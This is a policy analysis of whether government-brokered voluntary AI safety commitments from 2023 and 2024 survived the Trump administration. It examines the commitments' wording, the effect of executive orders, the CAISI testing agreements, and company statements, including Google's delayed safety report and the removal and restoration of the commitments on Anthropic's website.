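# Whether government-brokered AI commitments survive a change of administration

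## What did AI companies promise the American and British governments?

In 2023 and 2024, the American and British governments persuaded most of the leading AI companies to make public promises about safety. These voluntary commitments were not required by law, and companies faced no penalty for breaking them. President Biden's White House announced eight commitments in July 2023, and 16 companies had made them by July 2024. In Britain, Rishi Sunak's government collected some looser pledges around the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, then joined South Korea in announcing a longer, more precise set in May 2024. Labour replaced Sunak's Conservatives in July 2024, and Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025.

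In 2023 Google made eight promises to the Biden administration, including one to publish a safety report with each significant new model. In late March 2025, two months after Biden left office, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it promoted as its most capable model yet, without such a report. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that critics saw this as a broken promise to the US government, and that a Google spokesperson described a report as "forthcoming". According to Fortune, the report came out three weeks after the model, and one AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome". In August British lawmakers raised the same delay. Google DeepMind, the division that builds Gemini, replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those of the 2024 Seoul summit (*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach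 of trust*, Fortune, 2025).

In its April statement, as Nolan and Kahn report it, Google did not suggest that the 2023 promise had expired when Biden left office. It might have been able to argue this, since the officials who obtained the promise were gone and their successors had already rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. It is not obvious who could still have disputed that argument or released Google from the promise.

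### The 2023 White House commitments

Biden convened the first seven companies at the White House on 21 July 2023. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archive copy of that day's fact sheet, lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In September the White House announced eight more: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. It announced the last company, Apple, on 26 July 2024 in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

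The fact sheets only summarise. The full wording of July 2023 is in a short paper, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, and in plain words the companies promised the following:

1. To "red-team" their models, which means attacking them on purpose to find out what harm they can do. The companies would use their own staff and outside experts, and would look hard at biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, models that copy themselves, and bias.
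2. To share information with one another and with governments about dangers and about attempts to get round safeguards, through some forum that they would set up or join.
3. To guard the weights of unreleased models against hackers and insiders. Weights are the learned numbers that make a model what it is; whoever has them has the model.
4. To reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. To mark the sound and pictures that their AI generates, by watermark or some other record of origin.
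6. To publish a report with each significant new model, covering safety tests, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, and effects on society.
7. To give priority to research on the harm that AI can do to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. To build AI that helps with large problems, such as climate change and the early detection of cancer, and to support the education of students and workers.

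Some of these promises are easy to check. Anyone can see whether a company has published a report, which is why Google got into trouble over the sixth. Others are nearly impossible to break. A company that backs some cancer research and runs a training course has arguably kept the eighth. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 companies on what each had disclosed by the end of 2024. Because the commitments contain no test for whether a company has done enough, the paper divides the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators that keep the original wording. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had joined only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%. The average for the security of model weights was 17%.

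A zero on that scale does not necessarily mean that a company broke a promise. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence of what they did, and that a company may have good reason to keep quiet about its defences. The figures are still a useful baseline. Public evidence of compliance was patchy before Biden left office, so the change of government cannot explain every later shortfall.

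The list also has gaps. Ee and O'Brien note in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the fifth promise covers sound and pictures but apparently not text, and that nothing in the commitments document ties the results of red-teaming to the decision to release. As the first promise is worded, a company could find something alarming, release the model anyway, and still have kept the promise. The preamble does mention a "duty to make sure their products are safe" before release, but it is not part of the numbered list.

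The companies that signed in July made slightly different promises from those that signed in September. Five of the eight promises (red-teaming, protecting model weights, rewarding people who find flaws, marking AI-generated content, and publishing reports) apply only to models within a stated scope, which the White House changed between the two rounds. In July the scope was models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. In the September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the scope is models more powerful than the best the company itself has produced. A company some way behind the leaders, such as Cohere, might never build the most powerful model in the industry, and under the July wording it would then never have to publish a report. Under the September wording, which Cohere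 accepted, a report is due each time it produces a model more powerful than its previous best.

The word "current" in the July wording is also ambiguous. It could refer to the frontier in July 2023, which included GPT-4, or to the frontier on the day a company releases its next model. Nearly every model that a large company now releases is in scope on the first reading, but on the second a company can drop out of scope by falling behind a rival. Other releases will be less clear, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly in scope on either reading, since it outperformed GPT-4 and Google advertised it as ahead of its competitors on common benchmarks.

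The September version also softened the commitments. The White House added a sentence recognising that companies' responsibilities differ according to their role in AI development. It also made the passages on red-teaming and information sharing subject to privacy law, regulations and contractual obligations, and limited the list of dangers to those relevant to a model's capabilities and use. When the White House announced that Apple had joined, it did not specify which of the two versions applied.

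### A list without a counterparty

The White House published the July text as "a list of commitments that companies are making". OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* repeats the whole list on the company's website, credits the White House with publishing it first, and describes the process as "coordinated by the White House". The Associated Press' *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I* (2023) uses the word "brokered", which seems right because a government that brokers commitments solicits, negotiates and announces companies' promises without necessarily being a party to them.

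The White House text lacks terms that a contract between a company and a government would usually include. It does not name parties to an agreement, has no signature block, and contains no sentence in which a company makes a promise to the United States, Biden or anybody else. It has no procedure for withdrawing, checking compliance or settling disputes. It gives nobody the authority to decide what counts as a "significant" release, or whether a company's red-teaming was good enough.

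No one is responsible for monitoring the commitments, either. The Associated Press reported on the day they were announced that some called for outside oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Two years later, Wang and colleagues found that no one had created a mechanism to monitor implementation. The closest thing to supervision is a modest promise in the July fact sheet, preserved by AGORA, that the Biden-Harris Administration would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities". The promise was made in the name of that administration, which ended in January 2025. The lawyers Orzechowski, Wray and Shao concluded at the time that probably no one could enforce the commitments directly, since they are neither statute nor regulation.

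The text covers how long the promises last in one sentence, the duration clause, under which companies "intend" them "to remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The clause contains no date and no mention of elections, and whether any regulation has met its condition is disputed. It fits the way the White House presented the commitments. The July paper describes them as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and in September the White House called them a "bridge to government action". Biden's officials expected law to follow and made no provision for a successor who might not want any.

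### The Bletchley pledges

Britain began a little later and asked for less. In September 2023 the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before the summit at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, six did so on 27 October: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists a seventh policy, from Inflection.

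The British government's request covered nine areas. Six closely followed the White House list, among them red-teaming, securing model weights, and marking AI output. The other three, which went further, were monitoring for misuse, controls on training data, and "responsible capability scaling", under which a company decides in advance which dangers to watch for and at what point it would slow down or pause. But the government asked companies only to outline their policies, not to promise to keep them. It also published a paper of suggested practices, noting that these "do not represent government policy that must be enacted".

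The Bletchley summit also produced an understanding about testing, but it is hard to tell what anybody promised. The official record, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is a chair's statement of 2 November in which Britain, as host, set down what it took the participants to have accepted. The participants were the leaders of ten countries and the European Union, along with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. They "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. They acknowledged that developers have a responsibility to test for safety and that governments have a growing role in ensuring that outside evaluations happen. They also expressed a "shared ambition" to put all this into practice. No company agrees in the statement to give a government a model before release.

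Sunak described the same event more boldly, announcing a "historic agreement" in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. Under the agreement, governments and companies would test models together "before and after they are released", and Britain's new AI Safety Institute (UK AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) would play a leading part.

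The difference between the two accounts mattered within six months. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four major developers who had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems for testing had not yet given the institute pre-release access. If Sunak's description was accurate, they appear to have broken a promise or been about to break one. But it is difficult to find such a promise in the wording of the published statement. This ambiguity was enough to put the pledge in doubt even without a change of government.

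### The Seoul commitments

The next British effort was much tighter. On 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments). The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Nine of these had already made the White House promises, including all seven of the July 2023 group. The list grew under Labour. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records an update on 7 February 2025, and MLex (2025) identified the new signatories as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai.

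AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the original wording. Its verbs are firmer than those in the White House text. The companies "undertake" to develop and deploy their frontier models responsibly, and the Seoul text sets three outcomes for them to reach.

Outcome 1, which contains most of the detail, is that companies effectively identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. Each company is to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it will stay below them, and say what it will do if a model reaches one. "In the extreme", it will not develop or deploy the model at all. Outcome 2 is accountability inside the company, with assigned responsibilities and enough resources for the work on risk. Outcome 3 is that the company's approach is "appropriately transparent" to outsiders, including governments. Companies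 may withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society.

To show how they had met these commitments, the companies were to publish safety frameworks focused on severe risks by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Only this part of the promise had a deadline, after which a company had either kept it or not.

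The Seoul text also has no counterpart to the White House's duration clause. It contains no end date, no condition for ending and no way to withdraw. Its only provision for change is that the companies' approaches to the three outcomes "may evolve in the future", so long as they give their reasons in public updates. Read strictly, this lets a company change how it pursues an outcome but not drop the outcome, though no one is assigned to settle what the words mean. The companies promised only to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing whether they stick to their frameworks. When Computer Weekly asked the British department responsible whether voluntary commitments were enough, a spokesperson said the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

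The two governments that brokered the commitments announced them prominently but gave themselves no special role. The text directs companies to share details too sensitive to publish with "trusted actors", including their home government, defined as the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. For Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, that is the American government, which was not one of the two that announced the commitments. The British election did not affect this arrangement, but the American election put a new administration in the position of receiving the information eight months after the announcement.

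The Seoul text also repeats the White House promises. In one paragraph, the companies affirm their commitment to "current best practices", followed by the eight promises of 2023 in shortened form and in the same order. Ten companies, counting Nvidia, which joined the Seoul list in 2025, have therefore made nearly the same promises twice. Only the White House text has a clause about when the promises would end, so the Seoul promises have not necessarily ended, even if the White House ones have.

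### Lapse, supersession, release and disowning

Someone who calls these promises dead could mean several things, which are easier to separate in a simpler case. Suppose a paper mill promises, at a mayor's request, to test the river below its outlet every month.

A promise lapses when its time or purpose runs out and no one replaces it. The mill's promise would lapse if the mill shut down, because there would be no more waste to test for. A promise is superseded when a law or a newer promise takes its place, such as a state act that requires the mill to test every week. The person entitled to a promise can also release the promisor from it. If the mill made its promise to the villagers downstream, they could tell it that it can stop testing. A government disowns its predecessor's program when it abandons the program by statement or by neglect, for example when a new mayor closes the clean-river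 office and takes the pledge off the town's website.

The mill's promise ends if it lapses, is superseded, or the mill is released from it. If the new mayor disowns the old mayor's program, the mill may still owe its monthly test, depending on whether it made the promise to the old mayor or to someone else at the old mayor's request.

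## Did the Trump administration cancel the 2023 White House commitments?

None of the Trump administration's main AI documents of 2025 cancels the 2023 voluntary commitments. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI, which came out of the same White House in the same year as the commitments and dealt with many of the same dangers. An executive order is a president's instruction to the federal government, and the next president can withdraw it by signing another. The commitments are companies' promises about their own conduct, so revoking the order did not cancel them.

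### The January orders

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. In much of it, he told federal departments how to handle AI in their own work, for example by writing guidance, hiring specialists and appointing chief AI officers. Trump revoked it through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), where it is the 59th of 78 revoked actions. All 78 are executive orders or presidential memoranda. The 2023 commitments are neither, and they are not on the list.

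Trump also told his domestic and economic policy directors to review all "Federal Government actions" taken under the 78 documents and to propose more documents for rescission. The White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) rescinded a second batch on 14 March. In it, Trump explained that he had asked for lists of his predecessor's orders, memoranda and proclamations, which would not include promises made by companies such as Microsoft or Adobe.

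Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed on 23 January, deals only with AI. Trump had already revoked Biden's order three days earlier, as he confirmed in a March letter to the Speaker of the House, the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). However, the White House's fact sheet of 23 January, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), attributes the revocation to Order 14179. That order added a new policy, "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and a procedure for removing whatever remained from Biden's order.

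The administration came closest to acting on the commitments in section 5 of the White House's order *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It required three of Trump's advisers to review all "policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions taken pursuant to" Order 14110 and identify any that might obstruct the new policy. Agency heads would then "suspend, revise, or rescind such actions", or propose to do so. If this took time, they were to grant all the exemptions the existing rules allowed.

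The commitments would fall under this only if they were made under Order 14110 and were something an agency head could rescind. Nearly every company fails the first condition, because 15 of the 16 had made their commitments by 12 September 2023, when the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) still described the executive order as something the administration was developing. The order Biden signed seven weeks later referred to the commitments as already made, in a passage telling the Secretary of State to encourage other countries to support similar ones. Trump ended that instruction when he revoked the order, but the commitments predated the order and did not depend on it.

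Apple is a slightly harder case. It joined in July 2024, nine months after Biden signed the order, and the White House announced this among other new actions on AI, so someone could argue that Biden's officials recruited Apple as part of carrying out the order. Even so, Apple joined the 2023 commitments, and Trump's instruction to suspend or rescind applies to agency actions. The Secretary of Commerce can withdraw the department's guidance documents, but not Apple's promise to test its models. FedScoop also described the new order as requiring a review of "agency activities".

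Order 14179's statement of purpose contains its broadest language, saying that the order revokes "certain existing AI policies and directives" that act as barriers to innovation. A company would have difficulty using this sentence to get out of its 2023 commitments, because policies and directives are things that a government issues, and the companies made the commitments themselves. Apart from what remains of Order 14110, the only specific documents the order marks for change are two memoranda from the White House Office of Management and Budget about how federal agencies buy and govern AI.

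### What the action plan kept and dropped

Order 14179 also called for an action plan within 180 days. The administration published it on 23 July 2025, and AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces its recommendations. The plan criticizes Order 14110 for having "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime" and recommends that agencies revise or repeal documents that needlessly hinder AI. The documents it lists are regulations, rules, memoranda, administrative orders, guidance, policy statements and interagency agreements. Interagency agreements are the closest of these to a voluntary commitment, but they are made between parts of the government.

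The administration did want to free some companies from undertakings they had given. Its plan recommends reviewing the final orders, injunctions and consent decrees of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, and seeking to "modify or set-aside any that unduly burden AI innovation". A consent decree is a settlement in which a company accepts terms that the authorities can enforce. Because the government is a party to it, the government can try to loosen those terms. The plan makes no such recommendation for the 2023 commitments. Perhaps nobody thought one was necessary, since companies face no penalty for breaking those commitments.

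The plan's substance is much closer to the 2023 commitments than its language about Biden suggests. Under the plan, the government would evaluate frontier models, "in partnership with frontier AI developers", for largely the same dangers that the companies' red-teaming was meant to find, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The plan also covers two other subjects from the commitments, information sharing and security. Operators of critical infrastructure would share information about AI security threats through a proposed centre, and several departments would help developers protect their AI from hackers and insiders.

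On other subjects the two governments disagree. The 2023 list also included commitments to research discrimination and to develop AI that helps with climate change. In the plan, the Trump administration asks the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework for managing AI risks. A company that published its research on discriminatory models in the summer of 2025 was still keeping its promise, but the administration was unlikely to welcome the work. At most, then, the administration partly disowned the list, turning away from some of the aims behind it and adopting others.

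### Official silence

None of these documents names the 2023 commitments. Neither does the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), which reorganised the government's AI testing. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed in June 2026, doesn't name them either, though it includes a complaint about the "bureaucratic constraints" that the previous administration placed on AI developers. An official may have mentioned the commitments in a speech or an interview, but a passing remark would be weak evidence of a cancellation that the formal documents don't mention.

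The January fact sheet is not good evidence that the administration's silence on the commitments meant disapproval. It attacks Biden's "unnecessarily burdensome requirements for companies developing and deploying AI", but that phrase describes what his executive order established. The commitments were not requirements in any ordinary sense, because companies could break them without penalty, and Biden's officials said in September 2023 that the companies "have chosen to undertake" them. Trump's staff may also have had no wish to cancel them. To cancel the commitments publicly, they would have had to explain why companies should stop checking whether their models help people make biological weapons, and the administration wanted those checks to continue.

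At least one government page still mentioned the commitments after Trump took office. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced testing agreements with two companies in August 2024 and was updated on 4 February 2025. It still describes the tests as building on Biden's executive order, which Trump had revoked two weeks before the update, and on "the voluntary commitments made to the administration". This is hardly a reaffirmation, since the page is an old press release that someone edited and left up. Unlike the White House's own text, NIST's phrase names the Biden administration as the recipient of the commitments, and a promise to an administration seems more likely to end with it than a promise to the United States or to the public. But a press officer writing about something else a year later was probably not trying to settle who the commitments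 were made to.

The White House's September 2023 announcement is now on an archived copy of Biden's website, under a banner labelling it historical material "frozen in time". The banner applies to the website, which is no longer updated, and is not evidence that the promises have expired, though visitors could easily read it that way. The same page includes news that the National Science Foundation had brought its network of AI research institutes to 25, and the archiving is not evidence that any of those institutes have closed.

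The move to the archive shows that the Trump White House is not maintaining the list of sixteen companies, so it will not add new ones or record withdrawals. But the archive keeps the text public, so anyone can compare it with what the companies do, which a government trying to hide the commitments would not have wanted.

### Can a promise outlive the request for it?

The commitments arguably survived Trump's orders because private companies made them. A president can revoke executive orders, close executive branch offices and redirect their staff, but he cannot cancel Google's promise to publish a report with each major model, just as he cannot cancel a company's promise to its customers. At most, he could announce that the government no longer wants the companies to keep their promises. That would release the companies if the promises were owed to the government, but none of Trump's orders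 contains such an announcement.

A counterargument is that the promises made sense only as one side of an arrangement. The companies made them because the White House asked, and Biden's officials said they would keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities, write an executive order and pursue bipartisan legislation. By the end of January 2025, those officials had left office, the executive order was no longer in force, and the new president was promising to remove regulation. On this view, companies no longer had a reason to keep their promises for the government's sake.

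Some people who followed the commitments expected something like this. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, published between the election and the inauguration, quotes Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a think tank. She thought it "safe to say that he will not honor the voluntary commitments in full". The word "honor" is odd, since Trump had not promised anything, but it reflects how much the commitments had come to look like a joint project of the companies and the White House. She expected less federal pressure on companies to act in the public interest. Prem Trivedi, of the think tank New America, expected less pressure on them to disclose their training data and to explain how they had considered biased or discriminatory effects.

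The argument from lost purpose goes wrong here because both forecasts are about pressure. Weaker pressure from Washington is a good reason to expect companies to keep their promises less well, but not to think they no longer have any, just as a borrower still owes a debt after the lender stops sending reminders. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals made nearly the reverse prediction in the same article. He doubted that companies would stop investing in most of these areas even if the commitments disappeared as an explicit mechanism, because the standards behind them were not changing very dramatically. If he is right, good conduct since 2025 is weak evidence that companies still feel bound, since they might have behaved the same way without any promise.

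The argument that the commitments lost their purpose has some force for particular promises. A company cannot usefully share information about dangerous capabilities with a government that does not want it. But customers, researchers and journalists have as much use for published safety reports under Trump as they did under Biden. Companies also have the same reason to guard model weights, since a stolen model does equal damage whoever is president. At most, then, the change of government could have made pointless the few promises in which the government had a role, and the new administration turned out to want that role.

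### The testing agreements

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up within NIST after Executive Order 14110, signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST said each memorandum established a framework for the institute to get access to the company's major new models "prior to and following their public release". The institute and the companies would also work together on ways to measure and reduce risks, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart.

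The memoranda were no more enforceable than the White House commitments. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described them as "non-legally binding agreements". But they were two-way arrangements in which the institute received models, tested them and gave something back, and the company and the government each knew whom to talk to if they became unhappy with the terms.

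For the same reason, the memoranda were far more vulnerable than the commitments to the January 2025 orders. The institute existed because of Order 14110, and NIST had said that its tests would build on that order. A memorandum signed by an agency is also much easier to describe as an agency action than a company's promise is. Trump's officials could plausibly have used Order 14179 to end the whole arrangement.

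The administration kept the institute but changed its purpose. On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that he would turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He began his statement by claiming that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but the tasks he listed were less of a break with the institute's earlier work. CAISI would stay within NIST, serve as the industry's main government contact, and "establish voluntary agreements" with developers about testing. The U.S. Department of Commerce directed it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign adversaries' AI and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. In 2024, NIST had described research on capabilities and safety "across a range of risk areas",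 without singling out national security.

On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced CAISI's new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They built on earlier partnerships that NIST said had been "renegotiated" to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* identifies the earlier partnerships as the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

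NIST did not say when the agreements were renegotiated or which terms changed, so the differences have to be inferred from its descriptions of the program before and after. By 2026 the stated aims included a clear understanding within the government of "the state of international AI competition", which the 2024 announcement had not mentioned. The new agreements also support testing in classified settings, whereas Lutnick had spoken a year earlier of unclassified evaluations. Developers frequently provide models with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can examine dangerous capabilities thoroughly. Evaluators from across the government can take part. By 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

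The program therefore survived the change of administration with narrower aims and more companies. One of the new companies, xAI, had not been part of Biden's effort. FedScoop noted in its survey of the commitments that nobody had publicly identified xAI as having made them. Having the government as a party helped the program here, but the same power that let Lutnick rewrite the agreements would also have let him drop them. The White House commitments did not carry that risk, but no one could agree with the companies on what "current industry frontier" means or update the GPT-4-era list.

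A company that lets CAISI test a model before release is doing some of what it promised in 2023 about red-teaming and sharing information with governments, even if it now describes the testing differently. There is little other overlap between the CAISI agreements and the 2023 commitments. NIST's May 2026 announcement does not mention public safety reports, marking AI-generated pictures, or research on discrimination, and it presents the agreements as replacing only their own earlier versions.

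Four weeks later Trump went further with Order 14409, which directed officials to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced abilities in cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency would determine which models qualify. Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with the government to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in this part of it authorises a mandatory licence for new models. Trump was now asking companies to cooperate on safety without compelling them, as Biden had in 2023, although he asked chiefly about cybersecurity. It was already hard to argue that the government had stopped seeking voluntary cooperation before Trump and the heads of six companies signed their own accord that September.

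## What have the companies said and done about the 2023 commitments since the election?

No company appears to have renounced the 2023 commitments since Trump won the election of November 2024. Few have said much about them, and most of what they have said dates from the eleven weeks before his inauguration or the few weeks after it. These statements are weaker evidence than they look, because a company can say that its promise stands without keeping it, or do what it promised for unrelated reasons.

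### What the companies told FedScoop

After the election, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they planned to stick to the commitments. Three said yes in some form. Scale AI, which prepares training data for other developers, gave the plainest answer, saying it "intends to follow through on our White House voluntary commitments". Its spokesperson added that the company looked forward to working with the Trump administration, so Scale evidently saw no conflict between doing that and keeping the commitments. Inflection said its commitments remained. Nvidia said its position on them had not changed, which amounts to a yes if it already intended to keep them.

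Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment when FedScoop asked about the commitments. Four other companies replied without answering the question. OpenAI said it was committed to working with the Trump administration, as it had been with Biden's, and pointed to two posts in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, congratulated Trump and stressed the importance of an American lead in AI. Amazon promised to keep collaborating with policymakers. Salesforce spoke of creating guardrails for trustworthy AI. IBM asked for policy that would spare American companies burdens such as mandatory outside audits. FedScoop records no answer from Google, Meta, Adobe, Cohere, Palantir, Stability AI or Apple.

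Some companies' silence is weak evidence of their intentions. Trump had vowed to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and a company that wanted good relations with the new government had little to gain from publicly supporting another of Biden's projects. The evasive answers are a little more informative. When asked about their promises, OpenAI and Amazon talked about their relations with government. Still, neither they nor anyone else took the opportunity to say that the promises would end when Biden left office.

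### Answers from the week of the inauguration

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, got fuller answers in January 2025. Its report, *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), is about a different pledge, an accord against deceptive AI content in elections that 27 companies and platforms had signed in Munich a year earlier. But when the center wrote to the companies in mid-December, it also asked those on the White House list what they had done about each of the eight commitments. It had already looked for public accounts of their progress and found none for Inflection or Palantir.

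The Brennan Center published the replies as it received them, without checking them. In the appendix to its report, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), it explains that it assumed good faith and accepted the companies' written claims as truthful. The emails are therefore good evidence of what companies were willing to say in January 2025, but not of what they were doing.

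Inflection and OpenAI replied on 16 January, and Google and Palantir replied the next day, while Biden was still in office. All four companies addressed the White House commitments one by one, and none suggested that the commitments were about to expire.

Inflection's emailed reply was the most revealing. The company had no formal watermarking system, was "exploring ways" to involve independent experts in evaluating its models, and planned to publish regular reports on what its systems could and could not do. It had promised outside testing and public reports 18 months earlier, and a few weeks before this email it had told FedScoop that its commitments remained. Both statements can be true, since Inflection could still be committed to work it had not yet done. Inflection was not necessarily in breach either, because the July 2023 wording applies these promises only to models more powerful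 than the industry frontier, and Inflection may never have built one.

Palantir, which mainly sells software for analysing data, pointed out that most of the commitments were designed for developers of foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which other products run) and said its own work carried out their spirit. Under red-teaming, it described a broader range of testing and evaluation tools, and under watermarks or other records of origin, it cited its software's long-standing ability to trace where data came from. This reinterpretation is fair to the September 2023 text, under which a company that produces no new frontier model has nothing to red-team or report on, but it leaves very little that Palantir could fail to do.

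Google's reply is long and specific, but some of the actions it describes are only loosely related to the commitments they are listed under. Under the commitment to share information about dangers with companies and governments, Google listed its contributions to a federal program that gives researchers access to AI resources, its help with industry guidance and a safety benchmark, a competition to find failures in image generators, and its signing of the Seoul commitments. Signing further commitments does not fulfill this one, and nothing on the list describes Google telling a government about a dangerous capability. Under the commitment to publish reports, Google cited its model cards and technical reports for Gemini 1.5 and other models. A little over two months later, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card or technical report.

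Amazon's email matters mainly because it was sent on 28 January, eight days after Trump took office. In it, Amazon told the Brennan Center that it continued to invest in AI safety and security "in line with those commitments". It described red-teaming its Nova models, working with other companies on tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and building invisible watermarks into generated images and video. The email was late because of staff absences, so Amazon probably did not choose the date to make a point, but evidently no one there thought the inauguration was a reason to leave out the reference to the commitments.

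Amazon did less well on detail. The Brennan Center had asked for numbered answers, but Amazon sent a general essay. Its passage on security is mostly about protecting customers' data, whereas the 2023 security commitment is about protecting model weights.

Microsoft replied on 22 January and wrote only about the election accord. This was the second time in about two months that it had not addressed the White House commitments. The omissions could reflect a policy of silence, but the second may have happened because the reply came from Microsoft's director of information integrity, whose team works on elections.

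### The missing entry on Anthropic's website

Anthropic's website has a page, now part of its Transparency Hub, on how the company is meeting its voluntary commitments. In early March 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, noticed that the 2023 White House commitments had disappeared from the page. According to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), the deleted material included the promises to share information on managing risks and to research bias and discrimination.

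Anthropic removed the 2023 commitments from its website six weeks after Trump signed an order calling for AI "free from ideological bias". The timing made it seem that Anthropic was quietly dropping its commitment to research on discrimination, one of the parts of Biden's list that the new administration was least likely to want. But People of Color in Tech also reported that Anthropic left up its commitments on AI-generated sexual images, which Biden's White House had obtained in 2024. If Anthropic had been clearing its website of Biden-era commitments, it would presumably have removed those as well.

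Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied to the Midas Project that this was not "a change in substance" and that the company was working on a fix. "We continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments," he wrote. This is about as clear a statement as any of the 16 companies has made since Trump took office, but Anthropic had declined to comment four months before and made it only because an outside group had been watching. The White House had by then moved its own list of companies to an archive, so the companies' websites, which they can edit at any time, were among the few places where anyone was still maintaining a public record of the commitments.

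The entry was back by 28 August 2025. In a document of that date, Anthropic lists eight sets of voluntary commitments, with the 2023 White House commitments fourth, after two pledges made in Seoul and a code of conduct from the G7 group of large economies. An archived copy of the page, which Anthropic labels 19 November 2024, has the same eight in the same order. But the copy mentions the Anthropic Economic Index, a research project that the company launched in February 2025, so it must be later than its label and is not reliable evidence of what the page contained before the removal.

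Anthropic also tags most descriptions of its work with the related commitments. Its account of system cards, the reports it publishes on new models, has tags for the G7 code, the Seoul commitments and the Seoul AI Business Pledge. It has no tag for the 2023 White House commitments, although they include a promise to publish such reports. Anthropic includes the 2023 commitments on its list, but no tag in the August document refers to them. The Biden-era pledge on sexual images does have a tag, and Anthropic also mentions its work for the Pledge to America's Youth, a Trump White House initiative on AI education. The tags in the archived copy also leave out the 2023 commitments, so Anthropic probably did not demote them.

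Anthropic changed the wording of its promise to publish reports. In the archived copy, it describes publishing a model card with each new "model release", and in the August 2025 version it describes publishing one with each new "model family release". A family can contain several models, so the later wording could commit Anthropic to fewer reports than the White House text, which provides for one with every significant new model. But the archived copy already uses the narrower wording in its section on child safety, so Anthropic may only have been making the page consistent.

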